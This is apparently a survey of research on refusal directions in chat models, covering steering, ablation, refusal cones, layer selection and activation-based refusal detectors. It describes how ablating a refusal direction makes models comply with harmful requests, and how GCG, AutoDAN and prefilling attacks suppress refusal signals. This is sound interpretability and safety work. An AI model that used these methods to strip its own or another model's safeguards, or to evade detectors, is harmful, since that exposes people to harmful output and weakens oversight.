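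The search clearly failed on Gemma-2-27B. It chose layer 0, where the difference in means for a template token should be zero, and steering with this "direction" did almost nothing. A layer 0 result is therefore reason to suspect the search. COSMIC did find a usable direction at layer 21 with the other kind of edit, and adding it made the model refuse about three quarters of harmless prompts.

COSMIC's main advantage is that it can still choose a direction when the model's output words are uninformative. Siu and colleagues used a system prompt to make models refuse everything, so the first token no longer distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. When this affected only the validation prompts, COSMIC chose the same layer and position as before in 10 of 12 cases. When it also affected the prompts used to compute the directions, results varied widely. Adding the chosen direction to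 Qwen2.5-72B made it refuse only 1% of harmless prompts, down from 63%, while for Llama-3.1-8B the rate was still 95%. The selection method was therefore robust, but any selection method depends on having a good candidate direction to choose.

Siu and colleagues also report that in many of the chosen layers, the two groups' averages were nearly parallel. Groups with nearly parallel averages can still be cleanly separated. For example, the activations (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, yet the second number distinguishes them perfectly. A low cosine similarity between the averages is therefore a poor guide to where a direction should come from. Siu and colleagues call their 10% rule a heuristic that may not suit every model.

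### When the decision comes after the prompt

In a reasoning model, the end of the prompt may be too early to look for the refusal signal. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied three models that had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, and GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. They generated 5 chains of reasoning for each prompt and 5 replies for each chain, then scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.212 across all replies to a prompt and 0.108 across replies that shared a chain of reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the corresponding figures were 0.045 and 0.003, so the outcome hardly varied once the reasoning was fixed.

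A detector that reads only the end-of-prompt tokens has to give all 25 replies the same score, whether they refuse or comply, because the activations at those tokens are identical for every reply. At best, it can estimate how likely a refusal is.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested when the outcome settles by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and having the model finish it ten times. They used 32 prompts per model for which different reasoning chains led to different outcomes. In the DeepSeek model, the first few sentences often determined the outcome, and sometimes the first sentence alone did, even when the alternative openings were close paraphrases of each other. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually. The best time to read the activations may therefore differ between models. These two models also differ in size, so the contrast may not come from how they were trained.

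Yamaguchi and colleagues computed two refusal directions for each model, one from activations averaged over the end-of-prompt tokens and one from activations averaged over the whole chain of reasoning. The end-of-prompt directions worked best at layers 15 to 17, and the reasoning directions at layers 19 to 23. In every model, the reasoning direction came from 4 to 8 layers deeper than the end-of-prompt direction. At the same layer, the two directions generally had low cosine similarity.

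The low similarity suggests that the model represents refusal differently at the end of the prompt and in the reasoning, but some of the difference could come from how the contrast sets were labeled. For the end-of-prompt direction, a prompt counted as refused if at least 80% of its replies were refusals. For the reasoning direction, each chain was labeled separately and counted as refused only if all five of its replies were refusals.

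Neither position was clearly better. On all 487 held-out prompts, ablating the reasoning direction lowered refusal rates slightly more than ablating the end-of-prompt direction in three models, and considerably more in the DeepSeek Llama model. On a subset of 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, the end-of-prompt direction had the larger effect in three of the four. With GPT-OSS-20B, ablating that direction left 40% of the generations on the subset unfinished, so part of its effect came from damage to the model. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the layers using some of the held-out prompts, which probably makes both directions look slightly more effective than they are.

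### Tracing refusal through the request

All the candidates so far come from tokens after the request. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used causal tracing to examine tokens within the request. They took pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a question about making a bomb and the same question about making a cake. They ran the model on the harmful prompt and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the harmless prompt, replaced the activations at one position across three neighbouring layers with the saved ones, and checked whether the model now refused.

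They repeated this at every layer and position for 40 pairs of prompts. Replacing activations before the word that differs changed nothing, because the two prompts are identical up to that point. Replacing them at the word itself caused refusals from the earliest layers onwards, because this amounts to swapping "cake" for "bomb". At the next token, replacement did little in early layers but caused many refusals in intermediate ones. The effect then weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last token of the prompt.

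A larger experiment with 160 pairs and two 3-billion-parameter models compared these positions. In the Llama model, replacing the token just after the harmful word caused refusals in more than 60% of cases at the best layer, compared with about 30% for the final token. With a window of six tokens, the final position did slightly better, but the prompts were so short that the window often included the earlier position.

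Hu and colleagues conclude that the model constructs its refusal in the middle of the request, and that the last token holds a weakened version. Their experiment is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. Replacing an early activation can affect every later token, while replacing one at the end can affect few, so early replacements tend to have a larger effect even if the position holds no refusal signal. The replaced activation may only carry the information that the request is about a bomb. In this example, the token after "bomb" is also the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues locate harmfulness rather than refusal.

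Hu and colleagues used these findings to build a detector called SALO. It reads the activations of every prompt token across 11 layers (10 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and 5 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B). A small convolutional network slides filters over these activations, each covering 3 layers and 2, 3 or 5 tokens, and keeps only each filter's highest response anywhere in the prompt. A final linear layer turns these values into a score. They trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts, none of them known attacks, which were labelled as malicious or benign rather than by whether the model refused.

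Hu and colleagues set the threshold to allow a 10% false positive rate on XSTest, then kept that threshold fixed. They tested on plain harmful requests and three classes of adversarial prompts (Prefilling, GCG and AutoDAN). The table shows the percentage of each class flagged by a linear probe, followed by the percentage flagged by SALO.

| Test prompts | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
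| Plain harmful requests | 99.0 / 99.0 | 98.7 / 99.0 | 93.4 / 98.3 |
| Prefilling | 96.5 / 99.4 | 68.1 / 99.4 | 87.3 / 98.8 |
| GCG | 82.9 / 88.3 | 71.0 / 96.5 | 64.2 / 85.4 |
| AutoDAN | 99.2 / 98.8 | 32.0 / 98.8 | 98.8 / 100.0 |

On adversarial prompts, SALO is never much worse than the probe and sometimes far better, especially on Mistral. It has no such lead on XSTest, which tests whether a detector can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Its AUROC there is slightly higher than the probe's for Qwen (0.946 against 0.930), about equal for Llama and lower for Mistral (0.932 against 0.970).

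Hu and colleagues also tested an ordinary difference in means at the last token. On Llama, it had an AUROC of 0.90 on XSTest but flagged only 13% of plain harmful requests and fewer than 1% of the GCG prompts. The GCG result fits their claim that adversarial text can suppress the signal at the end of the prompt. Suppression doesn't explain the low rate on plain requests, which contain no adversarial text. Scores probably shifted between datasets, so a threshold set on XSTest was too high elsewhere.

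A test with parts of SALO removed suggests why it works. When Hu and colleagues replaced the maximum with an average, detection of AutoDAN prompts on Llama fell from 100% to 0%. Kramár and colleagues had also found that averaging weakened their Gemini probes. When Hu and colleagues instead used filters that cover a single layer and token, detection of GCG prompts fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%, and results on plain requests and XSTest improved slightly. Taking the strongest response anywhere in the prompt therefore matters much more than recognising a pattern across neighbouring layers and tokens. It also explains why SALO is robust to text added after a request, since later tokens cannot change the activations of earlier ones.

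Shifting the layer window by two layers in either direction on Qwen barely changed the results, but narrowing it to layers 10 to 15 lowered the AUROC on XSTest from 0.946 to 0.860.

Hu and colleagues list several limits. SALO needs access to activations, and they have not tested how to choose the window in models of 70 billion parameters or more. SALO also depends on the model recognising the harm, so it may miss an encoded request that the model cannot decode. Their tracing identifies activations that are enough to cause a refusal, but not which parts of the model are necessary for one. All the detection rates are for one threshold. A false positive rate of 10% would be far too high for a monitor on ordinary traffic. They expect a negligible rate there, because XSTest's harmless prompts are deliberately difficult, but they did not measure it.

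### Reading a layer-by-layer accuracy curve

Papers often justify their choice of layer by plotting a probe's accuracy at every layer. For an end-of-prompt token and two groups of prompts of equal size, accuracy must be 50% before the first layer, because the token's activation there is the same for every prompt. If it is higher, the code is probably reading the wrong position. The layer at which accuracy rises shows when enough information to separate the groups has reached that token.

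After the rise, the accuracy curve is often almost flat. Since the residual stream is a running sum, information added at layer 12 may still be readable at layer 25 even if the layers in between do nothing with it. The highest point on such a plateau means little, because with 64 held-out prompts, a single prompt changes the accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

The curve can also be low at a layer where the information is present. For questions that ask for the next item in a sequence, Billa's nonlinear network recovered the answer from layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B with 91% accuracy. The model's output layer, applied to the same activations, recovered nothing before layer 18.

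High probe accuracy at a layer also does not mean that the model acts on the information there. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a layer where linear probes were close to their best did not change behaviour, because the effect disappeared within a few layers. The effect reached the output only when steering covered a range of layers. Even within one layer, the best direction for probing a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that they differed in 59 of 60 combinations tested for truthfulness and sentiment.

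The curve also doesn't show what the probe has learned. With HarmBench and Alpaca prompts, it would rise just as steeply if the probe had only learned to distinguish crime-related topics from everyday ones.

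## Does the model use the direction when it refuses, and is it the only one?

A direction can separate refused requests from answered ones without helping to cause the refusals. It may reflect only a topic that the refused requests share, or a decision that the model makes elsewhere. To learn whether the model uses the direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

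They do this in two ways. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

x′ = x + αu

Steering adds αu to the activation x, where u is the refusal direction and α is the steering strength. If the direction drives refusal, steering should make the model refuse harmless requests, and a larger α should produce more refusals. In ablation, researchers remove the part of the activations that lies along the direction and check whether the model refuses less often.

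Steering can succeed by pushing the activations further than any ordinary prompt would, so it doesn't show that the model uses the direction in ordinary refusals. Ablation tests ordinary refusals directly, but it can fail to stop them even when the model uses the direction, if the model can produce the same refusal another way.

### The tests on 13 models

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For steering, they added the difference in means, without rescaling it, to every token at the layer it came from. They then gave each model 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, which the models normally answered but now refused. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous.

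The ablation experiment used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories such as fraud, privacy and disinformation. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them, and ablating the direction lowered the refusal rates.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" gives each reply a refusal score, based on whether it contains stock refusal phrases, and a separate safety score from Llama Guard 2. The two scores often, but not always, move together. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, Llama 3 70B with the direction ablated explained that the Earth is round. That reply contains no refusal phrase and nothing harmful, so a drop in the refusal score alone doesn't show that a model has started to comply.

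Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", but they use both words more narrowly than usual. By "sufficient" they mean that adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and by "necessary" that removing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones.

Adding the direction caused refusal much more reliably in some models than in others. The procedure for choosing a direction estimated the log-odds that a steered model would refuse harmless validation prompts, and required only that the average be above zero. The average was 7.7 for Llama 3 8B, which corresponds to a refusal probability above 99.9%, and 0.13 for Llama 3 70B, or about 53%.

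Whether the three Llama 2 models needed the direction to refuse depended on the system prompt. With their default prompt, which contains safety guidelines, ablating the direction led to harmful replies for only 4% to 23% of 159 HarmBench requests. The share was much higher without that prompt. The prompt may therefore give these models a way to refuse that doesn't depend on the direction. The ablation test used only harmful requests, so it couldn't show whether the direction was necessary for other kinds of refusal.

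Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof. They picked each direction from many candidates because it did well on similar tests with validation prompts. The result shows that each model has at least one direction with these effects, but not whether it has others.

### Controls for a causal test

A large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model and may change its behavior in many ways, so researchers repeat the steering test with random directions of the same length.

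Kazei did this for refusals of the "I don't know" kind, measuring each push as a fraction of the activation's length. On Gemma 2 2B, a push of 0.31 along the refusal direction turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 7% for two random directions. At 0.92, the rates were 40% for the refusal direction and 3% to 20% for the random ones. So the refusal direction had its own effect, but at the higher strength the size of the push probably explained part of the change. On Qwen3-1.7B, one random direction also stopped some refusals once the push was longer than the activation.

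A random direction is a weak control for ablation. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, on average only 1/2,048 of an activation's squared length lies along a random direction, so removing that part hardly changes anything. A fairer control would be a direction along which activations vary about as much as they do along the refusal direction, such as one that separates two harmless topics.

Researchers also need to check for side effects, because a damaged model may stop refusing only because it can no longer write coherent text. Arditi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks with the direction ablated. In the largest model from each of five families, scores for general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. This drop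 may partly reflect a change in refusal-like behaviour, because TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, where a model's caution affects its score.

Side effects can be much larger. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, tested four newer models. In Phi-4-mini, ablating the refusal direction throughout the first part of the network lowered scores by 22 points on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and 28 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. After that much damage, a drop in refusals is weak evidence that the model uses the direction to refuse. The same intervention lowered the other three models' scores by less than 2 points on either benchmark.

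### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions without averaging activations. They began with a random vector and adjusted it step by step so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it would make the model refuse fewer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

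The third goal made the result more precise. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8.3 points, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it by 4.4. Some of the usual method's side effects therefore come from other content mixed into its direction.

They then looked for whole regions of directions that affect refusal. Each region was a cone, built from N perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N and containing every combination

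λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. With three, it is like the space reaching out from one corner of a room. The λs can't be negative because subtracting a refusal direction should make refusal less likely.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by ablating 256 directions drawn from it at random, one at a time. The directions affected refusal to different degrees. As the researchers added dimensions, the weakest directions in the cone became much less effective, and this happened faster in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, results deteriorated markedly beyond four dimensions.

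A cone of refusal directions doesn't by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose that in later layers, refusal depends only on the activation's component along one direction, u. A direction at 60 degrees to u has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it, so moving the activation 10 units along that direction moves it 5 units along u. Doubling the strength therefore has the same effect on refusal as moving along u itself. Several perpendicular directions can all affect refusal through u in this way. For example, (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) are perpendicular to each other, but both are at 45 degrees to u = (1, 0). In five dimensions, five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine similarity of 0.447 with u.

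Ablation is a harder test to pass than steering. If an activation's refusal signal lies along u, ablating a direction whose cosine with u is c removes only c² of the signal. That is a quarter for a direction at 60 degrees, and a fifth for each of the five perpendicular directions. A researcher can make up for a low cosine by steering harder, but can't strengthen ablation in the same way because it already removes the activation's whole component along the direction. We should therefore expect some directions to pass the steering test and fail the ablation test. However, losing a fifth of the signal might still be enough to make the model comply with a request it only just refuses, so even the ablation results for cones are compatible with a single underlying direction.

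### Why perpendicular directions can interact

If two directions are perpendicular, removing one from a layer's activations leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at that layer. But later layers then receive a changed activation, so their outputs may differ along the second direction.

For example, suppose an activation contains 3 units of direction v and 1 unit of a perpendicular direction r, and the next layer adds half a unit of r for every unit of v. Normally, the amount of r rises to 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. If the researcher removes v first, r stays at 1. Removing v therefore reduces the amount of r after that layer by 60%, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

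Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in Gemma 2 2B. They optimised a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then tracked both directions across all layers on 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either one reduced the other's presence in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer considered. When they added a penalty for violations to their search, they found several directions that barely affected one another and still influenced refusal more than random directions did. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the ones before it.

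In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together had a steadily larger effect on refusal. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers together did not increase the effect in this way. These results are better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are, because mixtures of one underlying direction would be unlikely to pass the independence test.

This evidence isn't conclusive. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions towards the same example replies, generated using the difference in means, and they note that this may have kept the directions from capturing fully distinct mechanisms. They also imposed independence only at the last token of harmful prompts. Two directions could meet this condition and still act through the same final step, such as making the reply more likely to open with "I cannot". The experiments show several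 ways to change whether a model refuses, but not how much the model relies on each for ordinary requests.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues started with different reasons for refusing and computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal. These include hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, requests that treat the model as human, requests with missing information and over-refusals.

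In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It ranged from −0.06, between over-refusals and incomplete requests, to 0.92, between hate speech and crime. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for requests the model couldn't properly fulfil.

Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a direction from new samples of 32 prompts per group within the same category, the average cosine was 0.96 to 0.99. Those figures are somewhat inflated, because one category had only 47 prompts to be refused, so any two samples of 32 from it must overlap. But the gap between 0.5 and 0.96 is far too large for this overlap to matter much.

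Steering along these different directions had similar effects. At the highest strength Joad and colleagues report for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should decline and at least 88% of the harmless ones. They conclude that steering works like a single control knob, whichever direction they use. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which left refusal rates unchanged at about 50%.

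The style of the refusal did change. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the direction for requests that treat the model as human replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal anything. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand. With the general safety direction, it replied that the theft was illegal and immoral. The link between direction and style varied between models. On 25 harmful prompts, Gemma steered with the first direction always cited its limitations when it refused, but Llama and Qwen most often cited safety.

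The refusal rates are nearly identical partly because of a ceiling effect. At high strengths, almost every response is a refusal, which hides differences between the directions. The table shows some results for Gemma at two strengths and the share of refusals that disappeared when Joad and colleagues ablated the same direction.

| Kind of refusal that gave the direction | Cosine with the general safety direction | Over-refusal, strength 60 | Over-refusal, strength 100 | Refusals removed by ablation |
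|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 1.8% |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 100% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Questions with no determinate answer | 0.31 | 71% | 90% | 1.3% |
| Treating the model as human | 0.23 | 66% | 97% | 0.4% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 47% | 88% | 0.0% |

At strength 60, the safety directions had already reached the ceiling, while the others had not. So all the directions can push the model towards refusal, but some need a higher strength.

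As the last column shows, ablating any one of these directions removed few or none of Gemma's refusals, even though each direction could make it refuse. The earlier arithmetic suggests one reason. A direction only partly aligned with the one the model uses can still steer it, but ablating that direction leaves most of the signal in place. The choice of prompts also mattered. Ablating a direction from another selection of 32 harmful prompts, taken from the same dataset as the general safety prompts, removed 76% of refusals. So when ablation fails, the cause may be a poor estimate of the direction rather than the lack of any direction that matters.

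Joad and colleagues also ablated a single safety direction and measured how often the models still refused prompts in each category. Gemma had refused all the test prompts before the ablation. Afterwards, it still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts in the four categories unrelated to safety, but at most 15% in the safety and over-refusal categories. They report that roughly 30% to 50% of refusals remained in the non-safety categories across their three models, though Llama refused only 11% of incomplete requests and Qwen 15%. The Llama and Qwen results are harder to interpret because the test prompts were ones that Gemma had refused, and the other two models may have answered some of them even before the ablation.

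In Gemma, more than half of the non-safety refusals depended on the safety direction, but a large minority didn't. This is hard to reconcile with either a single direction for all refusals or a completely separate mechanism for each kind.

Joad and colleagues built directions from an even mix of prompts of all eleven kinds, which removed an average of 35% of refusals in Qwen, 38% in Llama and 46% in Gemma. As further evidence for a shared component, they report higher figures for such a direction: 87%, 70% and 81%. In their detailed results, however, those figures match directions built from other selections of prompts, and for Llama and Gemma they are the best of five random draws. Mixing still helped a lot in Gemma, where most single-category directions did almost nothing, but it didn't reliably remove all refusals.

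### A shared core of features

To explain why such different directions have similar steering effects, Joad and colleagues compared the sparse-autoencoder features behind them. For each of eleven kinds of refusal, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts, and kept the top 1,000. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features appeared in all eleven lists. They call these features the shared core. A smaller set appeared in only some lists, and many of those features matched a particular topic or style, such as legal disclaimers or requests to transcribe audio.

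On this account, each refusal direction combines shared features with a few of its own. Steering along any of the directions strengthens the shared features, which makes the model refuse. The direction's own features affect how the model explains the refusal.

The account is plausible, but the overlap of nearly 90% probably makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. An autoencoder activates few features at each token, so there may not be 1,000 features that are more common on refused prompts. The rest of each list could then be features that score zero, and code that breaks ties in a fixed order would pick the same ones every time. The steering results are more convincing. A direction averaged from only the ten highest-ranked features raised refusal rates in much the same way as the full difference in means, while random sets of features had weaker and less consistent effects.

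### Which parts of the model write the direction?

Attention and the small network in each layer both add to the residual stream, so a refusal direction at a middle layer is the sum of contributions from dozens of components. Siu and colleagues tested which components matter by ablating the direction in the outputs of only some of them. They removed components from the ablated set one by one, as long as the effect stayed nearly the same.

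In the four models, 28% to 48% of the components before the chosen layer were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect of ablating the direction in the residual stream. The largest individual contributions came from attention, which makes sense because attention carries information from the request to the tokens after it. The small networks made smaller contributions, and in Qwen3-4B two of them pushed against refusal.

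Siu and colleagues then ran the reverse test, ablating the direction only in the components they had left out. On their measure of success, this scored 2% in Gemma-2-2B and 3% in Phi-4-mini, but 18% in Mistral Small 3.2 and 35% in Qwen3-4B. The selected components are enough to reproduce most of the effect, but in the last two models the remaining components evidently carry some refusal signal too.

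The selected components also account for only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction, and the rest comes from components that hardly mattered in the test. A detector that projects activations onto the full direction will therefore pick up contributions that have little to do with whether the model refuses. In Phi-4-mini, restricting the ablation to the selected components, and to about half of the numbers in each activation, reduced the loss on both benchmarks to less than 2 points.

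The evidence is weaker for a second claim, that the refusal signal sits in a small part of each activation. Siu and colleagues found that the largest 51% to 54% of a direction's numbers account for 95% of its squared length, and that ablating with these alone was nearly as effective as using the whole direction. But in a random direction whose numbers follow a bell curve, about 55% of them would account for the same share, so the refusal direction is hardly more concentrated by this measure.

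### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Kazei tested whether a direction also controls refusals that have nothing to do with harm, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023...". The experiment used 30 questions about recent events that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly. Pushing the activation once, at the last token of the prompt, by 0.9 times the activation's length made 97% of the replies open like refusals, but only 30% of them ended up as refusals. The others typically opened with a phrase like "As of 2024" and then answered the question.

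Starting the reply with the same opening words, without changing any activations, also led to refusals about a third of the time. This suggests that the direction mainly controls the first word and that the rest of the reply follows from that word. A test that checked only the first word would have given a success rate of 97% instead of 30%.

Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers, so the model hadn't been refusing questions it could answer correctly. At least 93% of its previously correct answers stayed correct.

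Several directions worked here too. Kazei compared the probe's direction, the direction of one autoencoder feature and a direction optimised to produce refusal openings. They were 50 to 81 degrees apart but had similar effects at high strengths. The autoencoder feature's direction needed about half the strength of the probe's. Kazei didn't test whether any of the three is the same as the direction for refusing harmful requests. Joad and colleagues found low cosines between the directions for safety refusals and for other refusals, which suggests that Kazei's directions may differ from the harmful-request direction, but that comparison used another model and other prompts.

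The claim that refusal has a single direction therefore holds only in a limited sense. One well-chosen direction can strongly affect whether a model refuses harmful requests, but other directions can too, and it doesn't account for every kind of refusal.

### What this means for a detector

A detector has to score requests the model will refuse higher than requests it will answer. Neither causal test measures this. A direction that steers the model well can still be a poor detector, and a direction with no causal effect can detect refusals well.

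For example, suppose an activation has three numbers, and the model refuses whenever the first two add up to more than 5. No later layer uses the third number, but it happens to be 1 for refused requests and 0 for answered ones.

| Request | First number | Second number | Third number | Sum of the first two | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 | Refusal |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | Refusal |
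| C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Answer |
| D | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 | Answer |

Adding 5 to the first number raises the sum for C and D to 8, so the model refuses both, and steering works on every request it answered before. The first number is useless as a detector, because its values are the same for the refused requests as for the answered ones, 1 and 4, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. When the first number is ablated, the sum for A falls to 6 and the model still refuses, but the sum for B falls to 3 and the model answers.

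The third number, by contrast, separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but adding to it or removing it doesn't change any outcome.

Real models show milder versions of both. In Qwen3-1.7B, pushing along the autoencoder feature for the opening word "As" made a refusal opening the most likely continuation for all 30 wrongly answered questions. The feature was also active on 49% of wrong answers, so a detector that fired whenever it was active would raise many false alarms. Another feature, linked to apologies, was active on 97% of refusals, but pushing along it produced no replies that opened with an apology. Kazei also trained a probe on the activations before the final normalisation step. This probe separated refusals from wrong answers as well as the original probe but had half the causal effect.

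A detector doesn't need a causal direction, as long as the property it reads stays correlated with refusal, but that correlation may not hold on new prompts. In the constructed example, the third number might be 1 because A and B are both about crime. A student's question about the history of bank robbery could then have the activation (1, 2, 1). The model would answer it, since the first two numbers add up to only 3, but a detector that reads the third number would report a refusal.

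## Does the signal stand for refusal or for harmfulness?

Most refusal directions come from contrast sets in which every refused prompt is harmful and every answered prompt is harmless. The two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the direction could represent either or a mixture. Steering doesn't show which, because if a model refuses requests because it represents them as harmful, adding a pure harmfulness direction should also cause refusals.

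### What the usual contrast set mixes together

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. A harmful request adds 3 to the first number, and an upcoming refusal adds 2 to the second. The difference in means between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones is (3, 2), which normalizes to the direction (0.832, 0.555). Along this direction, the refused harmful prompts score 3.61 and the answered harmless ones score 0, so a researcher might put the threshold halfway between them, at 1.80.

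| Request | Model's reply | Activation | Score | Detector's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | (3, 2) | 3.61 | Yes |
| Harmful | Answer | (3, 0) | 2.50 | Yes |
| Harmless | Refusal | (0, 2) | 1.11 | No |
| Harmless | Answer | (0, 0) | 0 | No |

The researcher set out to build a refusal detector, but this one detects harmfulness because harm moves the activation further than refusal does. If harm added 2 and refusal added 3, the same procedure would produce a refusal detector. Both detectors classify refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones perfectly, so the researcher can tell them apart only by testing them on harmful prompts the model answered or harmless ones it refused.

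Those two groups also let a researcher hold one property fixed. Here, subtracting answered harmless prompts from refused harmless ones leaves (0, 2), the effect of refusal alone. Joad and colleagues made this comparison in real models, and the direction they got from harmless prompts was nearly perpendicular to the usual one. This suggests that the usual direction contains a lot besides refusal. It doesn't prove it, because over-refused prompts have other peculiarities (many contain words like "kill"), and the effects of harm and refusal may not simply add up in a real model.

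Researchers have to collect the two groups again for each model, because even models trained on the same data answer different harmful prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 one-billion-parameter base models and measured how often each failed to refuse each of about 3,200 adversarial harmful prompts. Two models' failure rates correlated at 0.984 on average if the models came from the same base model and differed only in the order of the safety-training examples, and at 0.811 if they came from separate training runs on the same data.

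### Two token positions, two groupings

Zhao and colleagues studied the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last end-of-prompt token, with only fixed template tokens in between.

At each position and layer, they averaged the activations for refused harmful prompts and for answered harmless ones. They then scored other prompts by which average they were closer to:

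s(h) = cos(h, average for refused harmful prompts) − cos(h, average for answered harmless prompts)

Here h is the new prompt's activation and cos is cosine similarity. A positive score puts the prompt in the refused harmful cluster, and a negative score in the answered harmless cluster. For example, if the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 0), the activation (2, 1) has cosine similarities of 0.990 and 0.894 with them, so its score is 0.096 and it joins the refused harmful cluster.

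Both averages come from prompts on which the model behaved as intended. The informative step was to score the prompts on which it didn't.

| Position | Harmful but answered | Harmless but refused | What the clusters follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | Closer to refused harmful prompts | Closer to answered harmless prompts | Harmfulness |
| Last end-of-prompt token | Closer to answered harmless prompts | Closer to refused harmful prompts | Refusal |

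Grouping by harmfulness at the last request token appeared in all three models and across most layers. Grouping by refusal at the last end-of-prompt token began in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tried two tokens before the end of the request and every token of the template. In averages over layers 9 to 20, the last request token was the only position where both kinds of prompt grouped by harmfulness in every model.

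This is good evidence that the two positions hold different information, but the prompts may explain part of the contrast. The models refused nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so at the last end-of-prompt token many of the harmful-but-answered prompts had to come from SorryBench. At the last request token, Zhao and colleagues judged separately whether a model answered, and could find examples more easily. Prompts from AdvBench would tend to be close to an average of other AdvBench prompts, whatever that position represents. The last request token also varies between prompts, unlike the template tokens, so if one dataset's prompts end with a full stop and another's don't, the scores could reflect that difference.

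### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues found that a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction can both make a model refuse. They computed the harmfulness direction at the last request token and the refusal direction at the last end-of-prompt token, then added each to the activations for harmless requests. At the best layer, Llama 3 refused 94% of the requests when the harmfulness direction was added and 100% when the refusal direction was added. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, but directions can be perpendicular and still act through the same mechanism, as with the cones in the previous section.

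The reply-inversion test uses a task in which increasing harmfulness and increasing refusal should push the model toward opposite replies. After each request, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the correct reply is "No", which also resembles a refusal.

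| Change to the activations | Normal reply | Prediction for a harmfulness direction | Prediction for a refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the direction on a harmless request | "No" | "Certainly" | "No" |
| Subtract the direction on a harmful request | "Certainly" | "No" | "Certainly" |

The results for Qwen2 mostly matched these predictions. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped replies from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly". If the direction represented harm, subtracting it should have left the reply at "No", because the request would only seem less harmful. The result makes more sense if the direction mainly controls whether the reply sounds negative or affirmative.

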